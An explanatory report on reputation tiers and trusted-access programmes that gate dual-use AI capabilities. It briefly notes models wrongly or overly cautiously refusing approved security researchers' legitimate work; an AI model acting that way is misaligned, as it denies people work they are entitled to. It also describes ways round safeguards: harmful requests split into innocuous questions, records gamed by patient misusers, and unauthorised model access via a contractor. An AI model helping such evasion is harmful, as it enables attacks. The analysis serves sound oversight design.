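# Reputation tiers for access to advanced AI: feasibility and incentive effects

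## How a record of restraint could decide who gets access

A reputation tier is a level of access to a tool that a person or organisation gains, keeps or loses based on a record of their past behaviour, usually with weaker versions of the same tool. In advanced AI, the tool is a model, or a less restricted setting of a model, that its developer thinks is too dangerous to offer to everyone. The most important part of the user's record is restraint, which is when the user had the chance and some reason to misuse a capability but did not.

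The idea responds to a problem with dual-use capabilities, which can serve both legitimate work and harm. A program that demonstrates a software flaw helps a defender decide what to repair first, but an attacker can build the same program into malware. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, but so may someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system and has split that plainly harmful request into ordinary-looking questions. The wording doesn't show which of them is asking, so a provider that relies on it alone risks either refusing the researcher or helping the attacker. To tell them apart, the provider needs to know something about the user.

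### What separates reputation from other gates

Reputation is one of several kinds of information that providers can ask for. An identity check establishes who someone is, which makes misuse traceable but doesn't show what they intend to do. A credential, such as a biosafety certificate, shows what someone is qualified to do, and a purchase shows that they can pay.

A licence is permission from an authority to do what would otherwise be unlawful. *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal to make users of advanced AI pass a course and an exam, takes that definition from a law dictionary. A clean record is closer to a certificate, which the same dictionary defines as an assurance that some act "has or has not been done".

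Real schemes combine reputation with other criteria. A driving licence starts as proof of passing an exam, but it becomes partly a reputation tier once drivers can lose it for traffic offences. A scheme relies at least partly on reputation if changing only a user's past behaviour, while keeping their name, qualifications, purpose and payment the same, would change the access decision. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI run trusted-access programmes that approve users mainly on identity, purpose and security controls, and relax safeguards for them.

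For example, a hypothetical provider offers three tiers of access to a security researcher whose job is finding flaws in software.

| Tier | What opens it | What the model does for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Open | An account | Explains known flaws in general terms and refuses to write attack code |
| Verified | Proof of identity and of a job in security | Examines code she submits and helps her confirm a flaw |
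| Trusted | Twelve months of clean use in the verified tier | Writes working attack code for systems she has permission to test |

Only the step from verified to trusted depends on reputation. An applicant can enter the verified tier on the first day by showing a passport and proof of employment, and a colleague with bad intentions could do the same. A "clean" record needs a specific definition, such as no confirmed attempt to attack a system without permission, no attempt to trick the model into bypassing its safeguards, and no account sharing.

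### Selection and incentive

The twelve months can serve two purposes. One is selection, or finding out who is trustworthy. The provider cannot see the researcher's intentions, so it infers them from a year of behaviour. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper about AI agents that hand tasks to one another, describes reputation in this sense, as a predictive signal of reliability, which nobody can observe directly. The inference works only if, in the verified tier, people who would misuse the trusted tier behave differently from people who would not.

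The other purpose is to give people an incentive to behave well. If the researcher values access to the trusted tier, she will avoid conduct that would keep her out of it or get her removed later. This can restrain even someone with no scruples. It works only if the provider is likely to notice misuse and trace it to the researcher, and if she cannot get the same capability elsewhere.

If a provider rated its users in secret, it could use the ratings to decide who gets access, but they could not deter anyone. A credible threat could deter people even if the provider learned nothing about their character.

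The record's two jobs, encouraging good behaviour and identifying trustworthy users, can also conflict. Suppose the trusted tier is so attractive that everybody behaves well for a year. The record then no longer separates the researcher from someone who behaves well at low tiers in order to misuse a high one, and promotion gives attack code to both. The threat of demotion remains, but it does little to deter a person who needs the capability only once. A provider could therefore report excellent behaviour in its verified tier and still be promoting people who plan to misuse their access.

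### The choices a scheme has to make

The policy group Aspen Digital lists five questions that a public framework for early access to cyber-capable models should answer, starting with who is eligible. To answer that with a reputation tier, its designers must first decide whose conduct counts. A record attached to an individual researcher follows her from job to job. If the record belongs to her firm instead, new staff inherit a standing they did nothing to earn, though the firm gains a reason to police them. Developers who build products on a model are a harder case, because the provider sees the developer's account but may see little of the people using the product. A scheme could also rate whole countries, as export controls do, but it would then treat all residents of a country alike.

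Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, propose risk profiles for categories of user, such as research organisations, governments and the public. Such a profile could give a newcomer a starting point, but it would not reflect the newcomer's own conduct.

The record can include only what somebody detects, such as blocked requests, confirmed violations and attempts to evade monitoring. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) borrows further signals from banking, including a jump in usage beyond the expected volume and a change in who owns the account. A scheme may combine these signals into one score or keep separate records by subject. *Intelligent AI Delegation* favours a portfolio of context-specific credentials because an agent with a high overall reputation may still not meet the demands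 of a particular high-stakes task. The same applies to people, since a year of careful code review is weak evidence about how a researcher would handle a question on pathogens.

Separate records would be short of data, however. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's published usage data that a check on every pathogen-related question would apply to only 0.85% of queries. At that average rate, eight or nine of a user's thousand queries would relate to pathogens. The other 990 or so would look clean but provide almost no evidence of restraint in biology.

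Somebody must also keep the record. The provider already has the logs, but a user it bans can start again with a competitor that cannot see them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes or a standards organisation, administer access tiers. Under the proposal in *The AI Driver's Licence*, an international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit. Neither arrangement produces a conduct record unless providers pass on what they observe. Providers may have little to pass on about customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs they do not keep.

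A tier can unlock a stronger model, looser safeguards or a different kind of contact with the model, which Kembery and Reed call an access style. Their examples range from ordinary chat to fine-tuning (further training on the user's own data) to inspecting or changing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Google DeepMind's paper describes two ways to restrict access to a dangerous dual-use capability. A developer can maintain one version of a model with the capability for approved users and one without it for everyone else. Or it can give everyone the same model and check permission only when a request would use that capability. The second design suits reputation tiers better, since the provider can promote or demote one person by changing one permission.

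Demotion works only if the provider can take the access back. Kembery and Reed urge particular caution over downloadable weights because no one can recall them. Similarly, demoting the researcher stops her from getting more attack code but doesn't remove the code she already has.

Finally, the system needs rules for moving users between tiers. Promotion might be automatic after twelve months or require a person's approval, while demotion can reasonably be quicker. Kembery and Reed want developers to commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access. When the evidence about a group is unclear, they suggest a sustained trial in a closely monitored setting. Publishing the rules strengthens the incentive, because users cannot respond to a threat they do not know about, but it also lets a patient misuser learn exactly how long to wait.

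Appeals matter most for the users these tiers exist to serve. A security researcher asks about attacks every working day, so automated filters will flag her more often than a hobbyist who never asks anything sensitive. Promotion may make this worse. *Trustworthy AI* (2024), which sets out a trust score for users of language models that handle sensitive data, treats a first request for highly sensitive material as a possible anomaly. Such a rule would flag a newly promoted researcher on her first day. To clear her, a reviewer would have to read the conversation, so the provider would need to have kept it.

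### Where the idea stands in the literature

The wider idea of controlling use through access procedures is a few years old. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, observes that a developer worried about medical misuse could vet users and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis, rather than remove medical text from its training data. Such vetting tests users' identity and purpose, and most later proposals use similar tests.

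Wybitul would base access on credentials. Users would need an identity check, at a one-off cost below $2 each, for access to moderately sensitive biology, and a biosafety certification for the most sensitive. Past conduct comes up only in one possible response to problems, "graduated restrictions for repeat violations".

*The AI Driver's Licence* also relies on a credential, which requires valid identification and five to twelve hours of study and testing. A single class of licence covers every advanced system and stays valid indefinitely unless new models call for new training. The proposal considers background checks, which Switzerland uses for firearms, but rejects them because they would add cost, delay and opposition.

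Toh and Jain score an AI system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it serves, and its declared use and safety, then assign it the highest tier that any of those scores indicates. Learning tools stay open to all, research systems require registration, and frontier systems go to vetted organisations with legitimate needs. The criteria "demonstrated safety" and "incident history" describe the AI system rather than its user. The provider can revoke a user's access because of their conduct, but the tier formula doesn't grant more access for good conduct.

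Cybersecurity has a related strategy called differential access, which aims to give defenders powerful tools before attackers get them. Defenders qualify based on their maturity (whether they can use the tool securely) and criticality (how much depends on them). An electricity operator could qualify without ever having used an AI model, and monitoring would begin once it had access.

One reason Wybitul gives for preferring credentials is that a third party's certificate is harder to fake than a chat history. Safety systems already try to guess a user's purpose from the chat history, but the user writes it, so an adversary can fabricate it. This is a serious objection to relying on reputation, because a clean record also consists largely of material that the rated person produced. But Wybitul concedes that certifications do not exist everywhere and that requiring them shuts out legitimate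 researchers. An independent researcher with no employer to vouch for her might still be able to show a year of responsible use.

Google DeepMind's paper gives conduct a larger role than any of these. In its access review, the user first submits a statement of intended use, and the developer checks over time whether the queries match it. The developer then reviews the user, using checks modelled on those banks make on their customers. Developers could ask for government identification, consult terrorist lists and media reports, and screen past queries for an "overall track record of safe queries". That record is one item among several, and the passage does not specify how long it should be, what would spoil it, or how much it should weigh against a good credential.

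A proposal that rests on conduct alone is hard to find. The nearest is by Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, who give each user a trust score and loosen the model's restrictions as the score rises. Part of the score comes from the user's own history. Leaving out a term that rewards consistency between one request and the next, it is

$$DT = \frac{a + 1}{a + n b + 2}$$

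where $a$ counts safe messages, $b$ counts unsafe ones, and $n$ makes each unsafe message weigh more. Older messages fade from both counts. A user with no history scores 0.5. If fading is ignored, eighteen safe messages bring the score to 0.95, the bar that Hu and colleagues set for the most dangerous material in their demonstration. With an illustrative penalty of $n = 10$, a single unsafe message then cuts it to 0.63, and the user needs 208 safe messages in all to get back to 0.95.

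Trust under this formula is slow to rebuild but easy to acquire, since the eighteen messages could all be about cooking. The formula credits users for not making bad requests even if they were never tempted to, so it measures something weaker than restraint.

Hu and colleagues do not let that number decide alone. The full score is

$$T = \eta \cdot AT + (1 - \eta) \cdot DT$$

where $AT$ is the trust that outside authorities vouch for, based on things like job title and professional standing. When a top-ranked authority backs the user, $\eta$ equals 1 and the user's own history all but drops out. When the backing is weak, or the history is poor, $\eta$ falls to 0 and history decides, though the system also raises the bar for weakly backed users as requests become more sensitive. Everyone must verify again after every ten high-risk interactions. Conduct thus counts most for people without strong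 credentials, and Hu and colleagues compare this to financial rehabilitation, in which someone who once defaulted regains trust through steady repayment.

They tested the system with 520 harmful prompts, 3,000 safe ones and invented user profiles, because they had no access to real user data. For high-trust experts, it allowed 97.53% of sensitive questions within the expert's own field and 0.83% of those outside it. Nvidia's NeMo, a commercial filter, allowed 48.15% and 40.94%. These results measure how well the system matches a question's topic to a verified profession. Because the users were invented, the test cannot show whether a user with a long safe history is any less likely to misuse the next tier up.

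## What the AI companies' trusted-access programmes require

Anthropic and OpenAI already sort customers into tiers, mostly for cybersecurity. Both companies rewrote their rules several times in 2026, so this section describes the rules OpenAI had published by late November and Anthropic by early December.

### The tiers and what they open

OpenAI launched its trusted-access scheme as a pilot in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) calls it "an identity and trust-based framework". The scheme is now part of the Daybreak product line and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

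Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes two schemes that the company used to run separately. Project Glasswing, which began in April, gave the company's most capable model, Claude Mythos, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. The Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for a wider group of vetted defenders. In October Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers.

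The lowest tier in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is Defense Access, which covers work such as investigating a break-in, taking malware apart and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds attack work done with the owner's permission, including penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weak points) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Specialized Access extends this to systems whose failure could endanger many people, such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. A company does not qualify for this tier just by running a power grid, because most grid operators only need to defend their systems. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

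At OpenAI, the tier also determines which models a user gets with looser safeguards. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but normally leaves the standard safeguards in place on the flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Red reduces refusals on all three and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. A newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red, so in practice OpenAI also has three levels. The one exception to the limit on Astra is that a Blue user can get reduced refusals on it if their organisation holds Red approval, whatever the user's own history.

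| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations for Defense; organisations only for Red Team and Specialized | Adults and organisations for Blue; organisations only for Red, though a few individuals hold it as an exception |
| Identity proof | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations add their legal name, address and registration number | Identity check for individuals; business verification for organisations |
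| Evidence of past work | Defense: a description of the applicant's security work. Red Team: vulnerability credits, certificates, test reports or similar. Specialized: proof of authority to test critical systems | No fixed list; OpenAI may ask about cybersecurity capabilities and planned work |
| Security controls | Defense: multi-factor login and short-lived access keys. Red Team: also background checks, company-controlled devices and network controls. Specialized: also single sign-on and malware protection | Individuals: a hardware security key. Red: single sign-on. GPT-6 Cyber: by default, a list of permitted internet addresses for API use |
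| Monitoring and data retention | Data retention and human review of automated flags by default; some organisations have an exemption | Monitoring; zero data retention is a separate arrangement |
| Seat limits | Defense: none by default. Red Team: 75. Specialized: 25 | No general number in the help pages; administrators switch on access for approved users |
| Grounds for removal | Activity that violates Anthropic's policies; serving customers without approval | For individuals: weakened account security, a plan that no longer qualifies, or another eligibility or policy decision |
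| Reapplication | Seven days after a refusal | Possible after some refusals and removals, with no guarantee of approval |

### What applicants have to show

Anthropic's list of evidence for Red Team Access is much more detailed than anything on OpenAI's help pages, and it varies by applicant type. A company with its own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must document its security programme. It can do this with a recognised security certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least twelve months. It must also name the team's lead and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It also needs one proof of skill, which may be a professional certificate, a conference talk or a test report with the sensitive parts removed.

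A bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report flaws in a company's systems. Having run one for the required twelve months shows that the company takes reports seriously and has a budget for them. It is not a record of good conduct, because it gives no evidence of how the company's own testers behave when they have a powerful tool.

A firm that sells penetration tests can qualify with any one of the following in its own name: a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalogue of known software flaws), authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a testing accreditation. A smaller firm that has none of these must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a document or client reference from the past twelve months.

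Of all this evidence, the vulnerability credit comes closest to showing restraint. Someone who finds a serious flaw could exploit it or sell it to a criminal, and a person with a credit has at least once helped to get a flaw catalogued instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* lists individual researchers "with a record of reporting vulnerabilities" among those who may qualify for Defense Access. But a credit covers only the flaws its holder chose to report, so a researcher who reported one flaw and sold three others would have the same credit as one who reported the only flaw she found.

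Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Wybitul similarly prefers certificates from third parties.

OpenAI keeps more discretion. It considers identity and "trust verification", risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee access. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide, organisations first fill in an intake form. Persona, an identity-verification company, then checks the business, and OpenAI runs internal "eligibility and suitability checks", whose content the guide does not specify.

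A surprising share of both companies' rules concerns account security. An individual who wants Blue needs a physical security key holding a login credential that cannot be copied to another device. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. OpenAI initially gave existing users until 1 September 2026 to comply, then extended the deadline to 1 October. Anthropic's Defense Access requires multi-factor login and the replacement of API keys (the codes that let a program call the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it also requires a phishing-resistant login method and bans long-lived keys.

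A conduct record would be of little use without these controls, because if someone steals a researcher's account, the misuse goes on her record instead of the thief's. Anthropic's seat rules help in the same way. Organisations with Red Team or Specialized Access may add only people from the team named in the application, and every administrator takes up a seat. An organisation that exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

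Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for most of the other security controls it requires. Applicants attest that they run background checks and control their testers' devices. A firm could falsely attest to both, though it would risk losing access if Anthropic found out.

### What the companies' tests measured

Anthropic tested its tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security reported these results:

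| Access | Trials that safeguards blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The figures reflect both how much the safeguards let through and how capable the model is when they don't block it. Under Red Team Access the safeguards blocked nothing, so the sixteen failures came from the model's limits or the difficulty of the tasks. Under Defense Access, every trial that the safeguards did not block succeeded.

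Those four successes matter because Defense Access is the tier open to individuals, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. They are hard to interpret because the fifty trials covered only ten challenges, and the totals don't show whether the successes came from one challenge or several. A determined user could also try a challenge more than five times. The test provides little evidence of how well Defense Access serves defenders, because it did not measure the tier's intended uses, malware analysis and the checking of suspected flaws.

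OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a narrower test. The company compiled requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several exploits together, and counted how often each model responded. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

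Blue made almost no difference because it removes only the filters around the model, and the model's own training still leads it to refuse certain requests. Red gets past those refusals by switching to a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks for a tool that gets around the Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's saved cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol declined with and without Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber declined too, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

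OpenAI drew the requests from the kind of work Red exists for, so the 2.0% doesn't measure Blue's usefulness. The 95.0% is a share of responses, not of attacks that would work. On tests of ability, the gap between the models was smaller and sometimes reversed. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits. On a harder exploit benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best within the standard limit of 300 turns, and it also scored higher at finding flaws and writing them up. At least with August's models, Red affected which requests the model would answer more than its ability to do the work.

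Anthropic's 34 of 50 and OpenAI's 95.0% can't be compared, because Anthropic counted finished operations and OpenAI counted answers. In both programmes, the largest increase comes at the access level that individuals cannot apply for. Both companies tested what an approved person could get from the model, without involving actual users, so the results don't show whether the approval process picks the right people.

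### Monitoring, removal and return

Anthropic requires data retention by default for everyone in its programme to watch for misuse, and people review the flags raised by its automated systems. It restricts access through Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock does not yet support that review. Organisations that already have a data retention exemption for the Mythos or Fable models can use the programme for internal work without data retention. OpenAI customers must request zero data retention separately, and those who have it generally need an additional arrangement, Private Safety Processing, before using GPT-6 Cyber through the API. These exemptions would leave gaps in any later record of customers' conduct.

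Both companies also limit approved customers' ability to pass their access on to their own clients. Daybreak's rules prohibit this, while Anthropic allows it in two cases, each requiring separate approval. A security firm's staff can use Claude on a client's behalf and hand over only finished work, or the firm can build a defensive product whose users never prompt the model directly. Anthropic considers direct access to the model the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer it. It sees much less risk when a client receives only a finished patch or alert.

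When Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at its sole discretion; narrowing would amount to demotion. Serving outside customers without approval is also grounds for removal. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. For someone who lost access through misuse, the help page gives no minimum period of exclusion and no separate process for regaining access.

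OpenAI's help pages explain removal mainly in terms of account security. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval if they switch off the required protections or no longer have a qualifying key. To regain access after fixing the problem, the user has to verify their identity and apply again. Misuse is covered by a Cyber Abuse Policy that every approved user must accept. It prohibits breaking into systems and doing dual-use work with malicious intent or without permission. A user whose removal notice cites a "policy decision" has to follow any instructions in it.

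In August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. By November it let an applicant try again if the verification system offered another attempt. Its support staff still cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. That is a serious weakness if conduct is to count for more, because a researcher who does not know what counted against her cannot correct a mistake or change her behaviour.

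When OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed Blue access from the affected individuals, apologised, and told them to reapply under the current requirements with no guarantee of approval. Some of them had presumably used Blue responsibly for weeks, but OpenAI gave them no credit for this in its instructions.

### Trusted access in biology

The biology programmes put even more weight on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to vetted organisations that can show who they are, who may apply for them, and that the research fits their mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. In the terms, applicants tick the statements about internal controls that apply to them. The statements cover channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate,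 and a named person responsible for insider threats.

Once approved, the organisation must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also report any change to what it said in its application. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety or security. The organisation also agrees to cover certain costs if someone breaks the terms and a third party is harmed. These terms give the organisation strong reasons to supervise its staff, but also a reason to keep quiet about a minor incident, because it could lose access by reporting one. The terms are meant to counter this by making it risky not to report.

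OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is more selective and is for institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks anything connected with weapons. Access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, requires a separate application.

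Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it announced in September in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. When a member of the public asks Fable 5.1 about life-sciences research and development, Anthropic passes the question to an Opus model. Approved scientists can ask Mythos 5.1 instead. When it announced the programme, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to admit more.

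Trusted status in one field does not carry over to another. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a trusted penetration tester who asks about pathogens faces the same limits as before. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends this kind of separation, but the drawback here is that users must apply separately for each subject.

### Tiers that rise with spending

OpenAI has long had a separate set of tiers for ordinary customers of its API, the channel through which other software uses its models. Accounts move up as they spend more and get older, and higher tiers have higher usage limits. Moving up does not require a review of the customer's purpose or qualifications.

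Of the arrangements described here, this one most resembles automatic promotion after a period of good behaviour. An old account has at least avoided a ban, and a banned user who starts again under a new name loses the account's age and has to repeat the spending. But customers advance by paying bills, which a well-funded attacker can do as easily as anyone else. Anthropic requires small testing firms to show a registration at least a year old, which works in much the same way because it excludes companies recently set up to gain access.

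### Whether clean use earns promotion

Anthropic's published application rules base access on a user's skill, identity and purpose, and give no advantage for a record of use without violations. Suppose two penetration-testing firms have the same accreditation, staff, controls and purpose, and both hold Defense Access. One has used it for a year without a violation and the other joined last week. Both may apply for Red Team Access on the same terms, and both keep Defense Access while they wait. A third firm that has never used Claude can also apply directly for Red Team Access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the access of any firm that breaks its usage policy.

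OpenAI's rules are similar. The company suggests that most teams start with Blue, but Red requires separate approval, and OpenAI tells organisations, "Do not assume Red eligibility from Blue eligibility."

A few details fit this reading less well. Help Net Security reported that Project Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access without a new approval for the models they already used. Anthropic said it would automatically evaluate existing members of the Cyber Verification Program for its newer models. Customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber also kept it after OpenAI closed it to others. Past membership clearly helps, and this may partly reflect a judgement of conduct, since Anthropic would presumably not have carried over a Glasswing member it had caught misusing Mythos. But these were one-off transfers for people who already had access, and a newcomer cannot earn the same treatment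 by behaving well.

Experience in a lower tier also matters for Specialized Access, because applicants have to describe the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. The easiest way to learn that is to have the model refuse it. A refused request can therefore support the case for promotion in an application to Anthropic by showing a need, although it would count against the user in a trust score like the one Hu and colleagues propose.

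The companies may also consider more than their published criteria. "Trust verification", "risk considerations" and OpenAI's suitability checks could all include an account's history, and a reviewer deciding on Red would have good reason to look at it. But the companies have not published any promise that a year without violations will count in a user's favour.

The security researcher from the earlier example could apply for both Defense Access and Blue with a passport, a hardware key and a description of her work, and might have an answer from Anthropic in two days. Even after a year with a clean record in both, she could not apply on her own for Red Team Access, the tier where the model will write attack code. She would have to join an organisation that qualifies, or start a firm, wait until its registration was a year old, make sure it had two certified testers, and produce evidence of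 recent client work. Someone with worse intentions at an accredited firm could get Red Team Access sooner if the firm put him on its named team and he passed the background check.

Anthropic could change this without redesigning much. Applicants can already choose between several kinds of proof, and Anthropic already keeps usage data for most people in Defense Access. It could accept twelve months of substantial use without a confirmed violation from small firms as another kind of proof, or open a limited version of Red Team Access to individuals who meet that standard. It would be harder to decide how much security work a user must have done in those twelve months for the record to count.

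## How those programmes have worked in practice

Most of the public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, whose members found many software flaws in 2026. That year, organisations gained and lost access for reasons that had little to do with their behaviour.

### What Glasswing's members found

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

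On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before getting access to the model.

Anthropic chose members for the importance of their software rather than their past conduct. This makes sense for a company that searches its own code, because it already wants the flaws fixed. The argument is weaker for individual employees, who could sell what they find, and it does not apply to a researcher who tests other people's systems.

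By late May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and that its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. It also reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is more useful because it compares two models on the same product, although the code had changed between versions and the team may have searched harder the second time.

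In October Anthropic announced a much larger total. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these vulnerabilities have been rated critical or high so far. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

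According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the 129,000 flaws come from just 33 reports, or about 3,900 per report. Scaling up from 33 reports to 200 members would raise the total about sixfold, so Anthropic's estimate is reasonable if the members who didn't report found nearly as many flaws as those who did. But members with impressive results were probably more likely to report them. The organisations also sorted their findings in different ways, and outsiders can't check what each one counted as verified because the flaws were in its own systems.

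The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint about the May results in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objecting that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, but his post includes no test of that. The survey can't settle the matter either, because it has no comparison group of similar organisations using a model that anyone can buy.

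### How many flaws got fixed

A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Todd points out in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives a total of just over 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the flaws found. The real share could be much higher, because many partners did not answer.

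The record for open-source software is easier to inspect, because Anthropic publishes a ledger of what its own scans find. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has tracked it since its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contains these counts:

| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September | 2 November |
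|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

Garrity calls this a "staggering failure", but the ledger probably makes the repair work look worse than it is. Garrity himself points out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings while the ledger listed 202. Anthropic also updates the ledger only in occasional batches. Still, twice as many repairs would be barely 1% of the findings.

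Open-source maintainers have limited time to read reports, and Techzine reported in May that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Some of the reports they receive are wrong or exaggerated. Claude rated 91.5% of one set of findings as critical or high severity, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Those reports go to maintainers without human review, so curl's experience probably overstates the error rate in findings that people check before sending.

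Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic. This may mean the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic's launch suggested, or that attackers had easier options. It doesn't show that approved users behaved well, because the figure covers attacks by anybody on flaws that Anthropic found and reported. An approved user who misused Mythos would be more likely to exploit an unreported flaw.

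Restricted access is meant to give defenders a head start, and Anthropic now expects that head start to be short. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) adds that Anthropic had still not published reports of serious flaws that were past its existing 90-day deadline. It has given the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

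### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a handful of people in a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg News first reported this two weeks later, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) identified the forum as a Discord chat and reported that the group got in partly because one member worked for a third-party contractor.

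Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had no indication that the activity extended further. Anthropic's statement leaves open whether its own monitoring had noticed the group before Bloomberg's story.

Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. The screenshots and live demonstration supporting this account are good evidence that the group had access, but weak evidence that it never used the model for cybersecurity. Tech Brew (2026) questioned how well a limited rollout works if this can happen, and pointed out in its headline that the group had access to Mythos before CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency, did.

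Better vetting of Glasswing's members would not have stopped this, because the group came in through a supplier. A conduct record might not have revealed it either. If the group really did avoid cybersecurity, its requests would have looked harmless and, under a formula like the one Hu and colleagues propose, raised the trust score of whichever account it used. The more relevant protections are controls on who can log in and from which device, like those Anthropic now requires for Red Team Access.

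### Refusals and missing figures

Models still refuse some requests from approved users, sometimes by design. Help Net Security reported that Red Team members cannot use Claude to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. Other refusals, including some by GPT-5.5-Cyber, are mistaken or overly cautious.

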